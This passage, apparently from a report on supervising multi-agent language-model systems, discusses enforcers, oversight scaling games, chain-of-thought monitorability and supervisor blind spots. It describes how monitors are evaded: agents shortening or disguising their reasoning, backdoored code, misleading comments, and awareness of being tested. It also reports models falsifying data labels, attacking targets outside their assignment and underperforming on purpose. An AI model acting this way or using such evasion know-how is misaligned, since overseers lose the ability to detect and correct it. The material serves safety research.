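A supervisor can still prevent some leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. If no agent may contact an outside site after it has read customer data, the coder can't send its signal. This ban on sending after reading is a safety property, but it also blocks every harmless request sent after the agent has read the data. Schneider notes that all step-by-step mechanisms intended to prevent information flow enforce a rule that guarantees there are no leaks but also forbids other things.

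### When every agent keeps to its own rules

Several agents can also do harm together even when each takes only permitted steps. Suppose the retailer gives each of its four agents a separate supervisor, which forbids the agent to send anything outside the company once that agent has opened the customer file. The table compares these four supervisors with a single one that follows the whole team and forbids every agent to send anything outside the company once any agent has opened the file.

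| Step | Agent's own supervisor | Supervisor for the whole team |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher opens the customer file | Allows it and bans the researcher from sending | Allows it and bans the whole team from sending |
| The researcher posts sample records in the team's channel | Allows it, because the channel is internal | Allows it |
| The coder copies the samples into a draft question for the database supplier | Allows it, because the coder has sent nothing outside | Allows it |
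| The executor sends the question to the supplier | Allows it, because the executor never opened the file | Blocks it |

The customer data leaves the company even though each supervisor works perfectly. Deliberate collusion could produce this trace, but so could three agents trying to get help with a database problem.

Under Schneider's theory, more supervisors of the same kind wouldn't help, because several supervisors together enforce exactly the combination of their separate rules. If none of those rules covers the group, the combination doesn't either. The joint rule is still a safety property, so one supervisor can enforce it if it receives all the agents' steps in the right order. This makes the example different from the secret signal to the help site, which no record of a single run could expose.

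The joint rule is crude, though, because once the researcher opens the customer file, nobody in the team can contact the supplier about anything. A finer rule would track which messages contain customer data. But agents built on language models paraphrase what they read, so a cautious supervisor has to assume that anything an agent writes after reading the data may contain it. When agents pass messages along a chain, this soon applies to every later agent, and the finer rule becomes almost as restrictive as the crude one.

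Harm can also build up from small permitted steps. If a local check holds only commands that delete more than 100 customer records, 40 commands that delete 90 each will remove 3,600 records without triggering it. A running total solves this and requires the supervisor to store only one more number. If several agents can delete records, all their deletions have to count towards the same total.

### A simple component that guards a complex one

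Control engineers have a more encouraging result for systems whose complex part nobody can verify. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture. According to Crenshaw (2008), the architecture combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a simple check goes through the list once to see whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list. The result is always correct, no matter how the first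 sort is done, even if a person does it by hand.

An aircraft's steering is harder to check, because no quick test can establish whether a command is the right one. Sha instead proposes checking whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft after the command. If it could, the system carries out the command, and otherwise rejects it. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the main controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

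The idea has a precise form in the work of de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, who built small "enforcers" for a drone that has to stay inside a fenced area. Let φ be the set of safe states, and let *R*(α, *s*) be the set of states that action α can lead to from state *s* by the next check. The enforcer uses a smaller set *C* within φ, chosen so that from every state in *C*, at least one action is sure to lead back into *C*. It applies one rule:

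if *R*(α, *s*) lies within *C*, let α through; otherwise replace α with an action that does keep the system in *C*.

A drone that starts in *C* therefore stays in *C* and never becomes unsafe. Here, *C* excludes a strip along the fence where the drone would be too close to stop in time. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the complex component chooses its actions, so it would hold even if that component were far more capable than the enforcer.

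The enforcer also has to act in time. In experiments with a small indoor drone, the enforcer's safety check sometimes took too long. When that happened, a separate enforcer that monitored only the time commanded the drone to hover, which kept it inside the fence.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, call this kind of enforcer a shield. Without one, an agent may crash many times before it learns to avoid it. The shield either limits the agent to actions that keep it in recoverable states or replaces a bad action after the agent chooses it.

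A shield for several agents has to check their actions jointly, because two drones can collide even if each one's move would be safe on its own. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four agents with ten possible actions each have 10,000, and ten agents have ten billion. Designers can divide the environment into regions and give each region its own shield, but the shields then need to coordinate whenever an agent crosses a border.

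### Whether the conditions hold for language-model agents

This guarantee depends on a model of how the environment responds to actions, a known set of recoverable states and a safe fallback. Sha also requires that the complex component can't corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one acts in time. Time is less of a problem for the retailer than for a drone, because the executor can wait for a verdict while a drone keeps moving. The other conditions depend on what the agent is doing:

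| Action | Can the supervisor predict the effect? | Can it reverse the effect? | Is stopping a safe fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change records in a database that has a backup | Yes, by trying the change in a transaction | Yes | Usually |
| Email a customer | Only in part, because the customer's response is unknown | No | Usually |
| Pay a refund | Mostly | Only if the recipient or the bank cooperates | Not if a deadline is close |
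| Send a message to another agent | No | In part, by resetting the agents that read it | Usually |

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) objects that formal checking of multi-agent systems assumes well-defined transition functions, which agents built on language models lack. A transition function specifies which states can follow from each state and action. This problem is less serious for Simplex than for methods that try to prove in advance what an agent will do, because an enforcer needs a model of the environment but not of the agent it guards.

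But each agent's environment includes the other agents. Nobody can calculate what the coder will do after reading a given report, so an enforcer can't sort messages into those that lead to recoverable states and those that don't. It can guard agents' actions on the outside world much better than their messages to each other. The retailer's enforcer could not have caught the researcher's false report but could have made the script harmless.

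To do so, it could define a state as recoverable if every original record is still in the database or in a backup. Before each change, it would check that the backup is complete, and its fallback would be to undo the change and wait for a person. This works whether the coder is misled, careless or malicious, as long as every change must go through the enforcer and no agent can alter the backup. The retailer could also have a counterpart to bubble sort, a short program that merges only records identical in every field.

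The guarantee would cover only the loss of records. The enforcer would not stop the coder from merging the wrong customer records or spending the whole night on useless work. It also would not stop the customer data from reaching the supplier, since no backup can undo a disclosure.

### Written rules in current systems

Companies usually start from written policies and regulations, which someone has to turn into conditions that a program can test. Tuan and Sanyal do this with an "operational envelope". A trace complies if, at every step, the agent has permission for the action, the subject falls within the agent's assigned field, and all the safety and regulatory conditions hold. Since each condition applies only to the current state and action, a rule about the past, such as "Always verify identity before account access", can be enforced only if the state records whether the agent has verified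 the customer's identity.

Their system applies the rules before deployment. It generates test scenarios from them and then approves the agent, approves it conditionally or rejects it. In a pilot across financial technology, banking, insurance and healthcare, the scenarios covered only 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, even though the regulations were written out in a formal structure. Scenarios built around imagined users covered 33.1%. The advantage over simply prompting a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

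Other systems apply written rules during the run. Tuan and Sanyal cite Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which enforces its rules in less than a millisecond and addresses all ten main risks that the security organisation OWASP lists for agents. That speed would suit a lightweight supervisor, but it doesn't show how many harmful steps the toolkit stops. Apollo Research measured this for Watcher, but Watcher combines fixed rules with language models, so the share that written rules alone would have caught is unknown.

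An agent can also follow a rule at every step and still miss what the rule is meant to catch. Tuan and Sanyal describe a Vietnamese bank that ran an agent in the background to compare new customers with a United Nations sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because a faulty setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names. A supervisor enforcing the rule "no new account without a sanctions check" would have found nothing wrong, because the agent had carried out the check both times.

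## Whether supervision holds when agents are more capable

A check that every record has a backup works equally well however capable the agent is. Most supervision has no such test, so a language model reads a step and estimates whether it is harmful. In a lightweight supervisor, that model is often smaller, cheaper or older than the agent's, so the agent may understand the task better than its supervisor does.

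### The case for a weaker supervisor

Checking work can be much easier than doing it. Sha's one-pass check on a sorted list does not depend on how the list was sorted. The retailer's supervisor likewise does not need to know how to write database scripts to find out that a script would delete a customer who has no second record.

The supervisor also has powers that the agent lacks. It can hold the coder's script for ten minutes while it investigates, and the coder cannot change the database in the meantime. It may be able to read the reasoning the coder wrote before the script, or the activations inside the coder's model. It can also have the coder write the script several more times from the same starting point and compare the results. Suppose the coder deletes awkward records in one attempt out of ten, and the supervisor is holding a script that does so. If the supervisor requests four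 more scripts, the probability that none of them deletes those records is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and in that case the original would stand out.

The supervisor also doesn't have to match the agent at everything. It can ignore thousands of ordinary steps as long as it stops the harmful ones, such as a deletion, a payment or a leak, which are often conspicuous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its September model, finds that for many severe kinds of misconduct, a monitor could recognise highly destructive actions without reading any reasoning. A harmful plan with several steps also gives the supervisor several chances to stop it. If the supervisor has a 50% chance of catching each of five steps, and its misses are independent, the plan gets through about 3% of the time.

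Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), writes in a personal comment that, at present, people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things.

### The case against it

Taylor adds that this may be oversight on "easy mode". He expects oversight to become harder as models get better at subversion, gain more situational awareness and take on tasks that are harder for people to understand.

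Slightly substandard work is harder to recognise than a deleted database. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that deliberately does poor safety research. Its actions alone may not reveal whether it held back or lacked the skill. The retailer's coder could likewise choose a matching rule that merges a few hundred customers who only look alike, and a supervisor that doesn't know of a better rule would see a competent script. Checking is easy only when somebody can specify what a good result looks like, and capable agents tend to get jobs where nobody can specify this.

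The supervisor's extra powers weaken in the same situation. If the coder deletes awkward records every time, all five scripts agree, so comparing them does not expose the deletions. If the supervisor doesn't understand the method behind a harmful plan, it may miss all five steps for the same reason, and the plan's chance of success is then closer to 50% than to 3%.

Agents may behave differently when they notice that someone is watching, in which case tests would overstate how well a supervisor works. And if developers use a monitor's verdicts to train agents, the agents may learn to get their work approved without improving it, which would make the monitor's approval less reliable.

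### Four games between Guards and Houdinis

How quickly a weaker overseer falls behind is partly a matter of measurement. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to get away with something and a "Guard" tries to stop it. They scored the players with Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

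*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

If the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning. The Guard's chance falls to 24% if the Houdini is rated 200 points higher, and to 9% if it is rated 400 points higher.

Each model has a general rating, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It also has separate Guard and Houdini ratings for each game. The researchers then fitted lines to show how skill in each role changes with general ability. They expected skill to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise, and level off once it plays perfectly. Results from a simple counting game roughly fit that pattern.

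The last column of the table gives the Guard's estimated success against a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points higher. These estimates assume the best available chain of overseers, which is explained below.

| Game | The Guard's task | What happens as models become more capable | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must work out which player is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
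| Debate | A judge must choose between two debaters who defend opposite answers | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must spot a hidden fault that a model has added to a program | Houdinis improve much faster than Guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must keep an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is the best but nearly uninformative, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins.

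Backdoor Code is the closest to the retailer's problem and has the most worrying trend. The Houdini's program must pass its original tests, give a wrong answer to one chosen input, and avoid the Guard's suspicion. More capable models won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot. The steep trend therefore reflects programming skill more than deception, and it may flatten once models can write a working backdoor every time. Even the strongest Houdinis did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest Guards.

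### A chain of overseers

Engels and colleagues calculated the 400-point figures from the fitted lines, without playing the games the figures describe. In their model, a trusted overseer vets a slightly stronger system, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps narrows the gap between overseer and system at each step but creates more opportunities for failure.

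A simplified case shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose that 100 extra points of general ability add 100 points to a model's skill in both roles, and let *A* be the Guard's lead over a Houdini of equal general ability. A chain of *n* equal links across a gap of Δ points then succeeds with probability

[1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/*n* − *A*)/400))]ⁿ.

When the gap is 400 points and the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, one overseer succeeds 9.1% of the time and a chain of two succeeds 5.8% of the time. When the Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one overseer succeeds 50% of the time, a chain of two 58%, and a chain of four 52%. A chain therefore helps when the task already favours the overseer, but making it too long reduces the benefit. Engels and colleagues also find that a single step is best when the task favours the Houdini.

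They also point out that a small failure rate adds up if each failure is permanent. With a 1% failure rate per round of oversight, the chance of still having control falls to one half after about 69 rounds.

### What the games leave out

The Guards in these games judge only what their opponents say and produce. They do not read the opponents' reasoning or activations, pause the game to query a database, or ask for five versions of the same move, so the games do not test much of the optimistic case. In Wargames, another language model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped, so the game does not test a real barrier.

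Other omissions make the games too easy for the Guard. The villagers in Mafia know that one player is guilty, while a live supervisor watches mostly harmless steps and has to limit false alarms. The games also leave out cases where honest agents cause harm together, such as when three agents pass customer data along a chain until it leaves the company. The Houdinis were instructed to cheat, and their cheating may look different from misconduct that an agent learned in training.

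The models date from early 2025 or before and are now far behind, and votes on a website are a rough measure of ability, so a success rate of 10% is a poor forecast of how any real supervisor would perform. The differences between the games are more useful, because they suggest that a designer should look for tasks in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than its opponent does.

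### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The retailer's coder might write that the researcher has identified the records as test entries, or that the records keep crashing its script and must be deleted. The script is the same in both cases, but a supervisor could use the reasoning to decide whether to correct the researcher's report or remove the coder's access to the database.

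An agent may write down even a bad intention because it needs to write in order to reason. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a long problem it has to store intermediate results, and its own writing is a natural place for them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain that thinking out loud makes models more capable and moves more of the relevant computation into ordinary language. They call the resulting opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile, and expect monitors that rely on it to miss some misconduct.

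*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning can work even if the text includes irrelevant remarks and omits reasoning about harmless tasks, as long as any dangerous plan that requires reasoning appears in readable form. This condition fails if the model writes no reasoning or writes it in some kind of code.

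*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 study from OpenAI, measured how well monitors read such text. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Some tests add a hint to the task and ask whether the hint changed the answer. Others ask which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a programming test. The score is the share of true cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears, which in terms of the miss rate *m* and the false alarm rate *f* is

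(1 − *m*)(1 − *f*).

A monitor that misses 20% of the cases it should flag and wrongly flags 5% of the rest scores 0.76. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and one that flags every case scores 0. Monitors that could read the agent's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

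Tests with hints gave less reassuring results. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Anthropic found in April 2025 that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Exame also reports that Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, so counting mentions may make reasoning look less faithful than it is.

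The method also has a problem. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it without the hint. A monitor that finds no trace of the hint would then be right. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test sets and a filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to such noise.

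### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its researchers had asked 13 models to change how they wrote their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. The models' success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI took this as a reassuring sign that models would also struggle to disguise their reasoning from a monitor.

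GPT-6 Astra ended that reassurance six months later. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor, using figures from OpenAI's system card.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about how to write its reasoning, in OpenAI's test | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of the maths problems it solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

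The first row covers reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The last row estimates how many minutes a strong student would need. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports a later AISI estimate of about 40 minutes for Astra, compared with at most six for earlier models. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

OpenAI also repeated its monitoring tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. It found Astra less monitorable than Sol at most reasoning lengths, whether the monitor read only the reasoning or also saw the actions. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI attributes this gain partly to Astra's final answers, which acknowledged more openly what had influenced them, and partly to quirks of the tests.

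Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none, which left the monitor less to read. When OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, much of the gap closed. The gap remained in a test of destructive actions and in one set of health questions, where Astra gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that the researchers' added information had influenced.

Agents' reasoning is short partly because developers limit it to save computation. The Russian business magazine Инк describes an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation. Lightweight supervision therefore faces a trade-off, since shortening the agents' reasoning saves computation but leaves the supervisor with less evidence.

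In adversarial tests, Astra was better than Sol at avoiding detection by OpenAI's monitors. But when OpenAI gave Astra a programming job alongside maths problems that it could not solve without writing out its reasoning, a monitor with full access always detected the maths. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably cannot hide complex reasoning inside innocent text.

*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* considers OpenAI's claims on this point unjustified. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) raises the separate objection stated in its title. For a script that deletes records, a task may require the coder to write out how the script will work but not its reason for deleting them, which is what the monitor needs.

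A model's control over its reasoning is also an imperfect predictor of how well monitors work. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kinds of control and monitoring tested. A model that can write in alternating capitals on request does not necessarily leave out its motives.

### Whether models notice that they are being tested

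A supervisor's test results are a good guide to its performance in real use only if agents behave the same way in both settings. OpenAI had Astra and Sol each continue 54,218 past coding tasks in a simulated workspace. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, and Sol's did in 2.8%. The figure was 0.76% in the original sessions, which were real and came from several models.

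The rate was much higher in tests designed to bring out deception or sabotage. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's, and in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest setting. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo does not consider low rates of misconduct in its tests substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model often suspected a test and Apollo had little time.

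The suspicion also appears in real use. Exame reports a November 2026 study in which OpenAI looked for it in six models and found it in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined.

Suspecting a test may not change what a model does. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol. However, this excludes only the tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less than Sol did. Astra also wrote substantially less reasoning when it was told that a monitor was reading it, although nobody had asked it to hide anything.

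An agent can also make the opposite mistake and take a real system for a test. In AISI's simulated security exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, but AISI could not establish whether this influenced the attacks. The result would be less alarming if Astra attacked only what it correctly identified as fake. However, AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before overstepping their limits.

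The effect of live supervision depends on whether the agent changes its behavior or only what it writes. The retailer loses nothing if the coder behaves well because a supervisor reads every step, but it does lose if the coder keeps its bad habits and writes less about them.

### Training on the monitor's verdict

Developers may want to train agents on a monitor's verdicts, which identify behaviour they want to remove, but this training can leave behind the harmful behaviour that the monitor misses. Suppose the coder produces 1,000 kinds of script in training, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of the harmful kinds and nothing else. If training eliminates only the flagged kinds, 910 remain, of which 10 are harmful. The share that is harmful falls from 10% to about 1%, but the monitor misses all the harmful kinds that remain, so a lack of flags no longer distinguishes a good coder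 from a bad one.

Training agents on their written reasoning is also risky, because an agent can satisfy the monitor by changing what it writes without changing what it does. Exame describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and did not mention the hints. The researchers rewarded only the answers, so reasoning can become misleading even when nobody grades it.

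The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that rewarding good reasoning steps may improve safety, but that training the reasoning this way may make it less useful to a monitor. The Forum leaves open whether future research will show that the trade-off is worthwhile.

OpenAI has also accidentally graded models' reasoning during RL training. It investigated the affected models and concluded that the grading probably did not substantially affect monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepted this conclusion, and the reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had.

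Avoiding such grading is not enough to keep reasoning monitorable. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, yet Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI looked for the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could both increase control. OpenAI calls these imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) is more hopeful about reinforcement learning, arguing that training on tasks with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor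 even when no one is aiming for that.

The retailer could run into the same problem without training a model itself. Blocking scripts doesn't by itself change the coder's model. But if a developer later uses the blocked scripts to train the next model on what to avoid, that model will have learned from the supervisor's verdicts. The retailer should then test its supervisor again on harmful scripts that weren't used in the training.

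### Where the two cases part

The optimistic case depends on how much harder checking becomes as agents improve. For some actions the difficulty hardly changes, because a query can show whether a record has a duplicate no matter who wrote the script. To check a research result or a large program, the supervisor may need most of the skill that produced it. Agents' written reasoning used to help a weaker supervisor by giving it some access to their motives. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from AISI's own tests that many of the properties that made this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A lightweight supervisor is therefore more reliable when it checks for a short list of recognisable actions than when it judges whether an agent is working honestly.

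Supervisors improve too, since developers can upgrade the models they run on. But a company has no stronger trusted model to watch its strongest one, and the newest monitors are not lightweight. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, and says this takes significant computing power. *Learning to Be Monitored* argues that a better monitor cannot make up for information missing from an agent's reasoning.

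A newer monitor can miss more violations when it also sees the agent's reasoning. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which the older GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The number of records is unknown, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The cause is also unknown. A persuasive explanation may have made a bad action look acceptable, though a monitor from the same family may also share the agent's blind spots. A cautious developer could add a separate check that sees only the actions and stop a step if either check flags it.

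The two sides also expect different things of supervision. A miss rate of 19% is alarming if supervision has to contain an agent that is trying to cause harm, but it may be tolerable if supervision only has to catch occasional lapses by an agent that mostly behaves well. OpenAI takes the second position. It regards the model's own alignment as the main, irreplaceable protection, and monitoring as an additional layer that also shows developers what to fix. On this view, Astra can be harder to monitor than Sol and still be safer, because it attempts less harm.

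That view rests mainly on how often a monitor flagged serious misconduct in the 54,218 simulated tasks: 34 times for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's count could be lower partly because the monitor missed more of its misconduct. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious actions, Sol took about 81 of them, and Astra could have taken as many only if the monitor caught just 42% of Astra's. A drop in detection that large seems unlikely for actions as visible as deleting data or bypassing access controls, so much of the improvement is probably real. This argument is weaker for quiet underperformance, which leaves little for a monitor to flag.

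Multiplying the failure rates of training and supervision can also understate the risk. If an agent attempts harm in one task out of 1,000 and the supervisor misses one attempt in ten, harm should get through once in 10,000 tasks. That holds only if the attempts that remain after training are as easy to detect as those it removed. They may be harder to detect, particularly if developers used a similar monitor to decide what training should remove. Developers also judge whether training worked partly by reading the model's reasoning. If the model writes less of its reasoning, supervision becomes weaker, and so does the evidence for relying on training instead.

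## How supervisors are kept trustworthy

Even a capable supervisor may let a harmful step through. With the retailer's script, this could happen in five ways. A comment in the script might convince the supervisor that someone has approved the deletion. The supervisor might believe, as the researcher does, that an empty "region" field marks a test entry. It might judge the script too leniently because the supervisor and the coder run on the same model. It might cooperate with the coder against the retailer's wishes. Or a manager in a hurry might have told it to ignore deletions.

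The cause of a failure matters because each remedy works against only some of these failures. A supervisor built on another company's model might not share the researcher's mistake, but the manager could still tell it to ignore deletions.

### Misleading text

A supervisor has to read text that people and other agents wrote, so anyone who can influence that text may be able to influence the verdict. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2026) notes that most frameworks for multi-agent systems let agents act on messages without verifying them. It also reports that attacks using manipulated tool results succeeded 20% to 87% of the time in tests of single agents. The agents tested were doing tasks, not supervising, but a supervisor built on a similar model may be about as easy to mislead.

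The text need not come from an attacker. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a comment claiming that a bug had been fixed was enough to get faulty code accepted. In AISI's simulation, a monitor missed far more violations when it also read the agent's reasoning. An honest coder that believes the researcher's report will defend the deletion sincerely, which may make its explanation more convincing.

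It is safer for a supervisor to check claims against records that the agents can't edit than to judge how plausible the claims sound. The monitor in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* checked approvals against such records.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose two supervisors each miss 10% of harmful steps, and either can stop a step. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful steps. If they miss exactly the same steps, the pair still misses 10%, and the second supervisor adds overhead without catching any more harmful steps.

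Most pairs fall somewhere in between, and a measure called error consistency shows where. Let *c*ₒ be the share of harmful steps on which the two supervisors are both right or both wrong, and let *c*ₑ be the share expected by chance. Error consistency is

*k* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ),

which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If both supervisors have the same miss rate *m*, then *c*ₑ = (1 − *m*)² + *m*², and the chance that both miss a harmful step works out as

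*m*² + *km*(1 − *m*).

If each supervisor misses 10% of harmful steps, 1% get past both when *k* is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1. Raw agreement is a poor guide to *k*, because two independent supervisors with these miss rates already agree on 82% of harmful steps. Agreement of 91% looks only slightly higher, but it means that *k* is 0.5 and that 5.5 times as many harmful steps get past both supervisors as would if they were independent.

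Adding more supervisors doesn't solve the problem if they all have the same blind spot. Suppose each supervisor misses 10% of harmful steps, and half of those misses are steps that no supervisor recognises, while the other half are independent. Two supervisors together would then miss about 5.3% of harmful steps, and a hundred would still miss about 5%.

A supervisor gives less protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose a coding agent writes a harmful script in 10% of jobs. If the supervisor misses 10% of those scripts, harmful scripts get through in 1% of jobs. If it accepts all of them because it shares the agent's mistakes, they get through in 10% of jobs, the same as with no supervisor. A miss rate measured on a different agent's mistakes can therefore be much too low.

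Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar language models' mistakes are. They refined error consistency so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement, and so that the measure uses the probability a model gives to every answer instead of only its top choice. If models 1 and 2 give option *o* the probabilities *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*), their observed agreement is the average over all questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*)*p*₂(*o*). For questions with *n* options, the agreement expected by chance is

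*q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)/(*n* − 1),

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. Putting these two values into the formula for *k* gives the new measure, called CAPA.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key and relied on their own knowledge. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave an objective score and a CAPA value for each pair. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this arose because more accurate models also resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those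 from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%.

Goel and colleagues compare judge models that give higher scores to models similar to themselves with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. A judge can do this without any such preference, because it will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer.

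Choosing a supervisor model from a different company may help less than it used to. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The study used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so the overlap may be quite different for current models that judge agents' actions.

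Better models can still make a safer pair, because they make fewer mistakes in total. Suppose each supervisor's miss rate falls from 10% to 4% while *k* rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The pair's miss rate falls slightly, from 2.8% to about 2.5%, but the second supervisor now catches only 38% of the first one's misses, down from 72%.

The retailer can measure how much two supervisors' misses overlap by giving both the same 200 harmful scripts. If each misses 20 and their misses are independent, about two scripts should get past both. If 14 get past both, the pair's miss rate is 7%, and the money for the second supervisor might be better spent on giving the first one access to the database.

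### Leniency towards a model's own work

Many coding agents review their own work, which needs no separate supervisor. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested whether models judge their own actions fairly by having ten models rate code changes and other actions in different conversation layouts. In the baseline, the user presented the action in a new conversation. In the other layouts, the model either rated the action in the same response that produced it, or was asked by the user to rate an action shown as its own previous turn.

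One test used real software faults and checked each proposed fix by running the project's tests. In the baseline, ratings separated working fixes from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own fix in answer to a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when it rated the fix in the same response that proposed it. The ratings rose mainly for faulty fixes, the ones a reviewer most needs to catch.

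In another test, the researchers planted code comments that led models to write security flaws, and kept only the cases where this worked. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the flawed code when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 when the leak was its own. The opposite pattern, with a high rating for its own leak and a low one in a new conversation, was five to ten times less common.

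Telling a model that it had written the code usually made a difference of less than half a point out of ten. The bias came from the layout of the conversation, and it was much weaker or absent when the action in the model's "own" turn came from another model. Giving the model more room to reason had no consistent effect.

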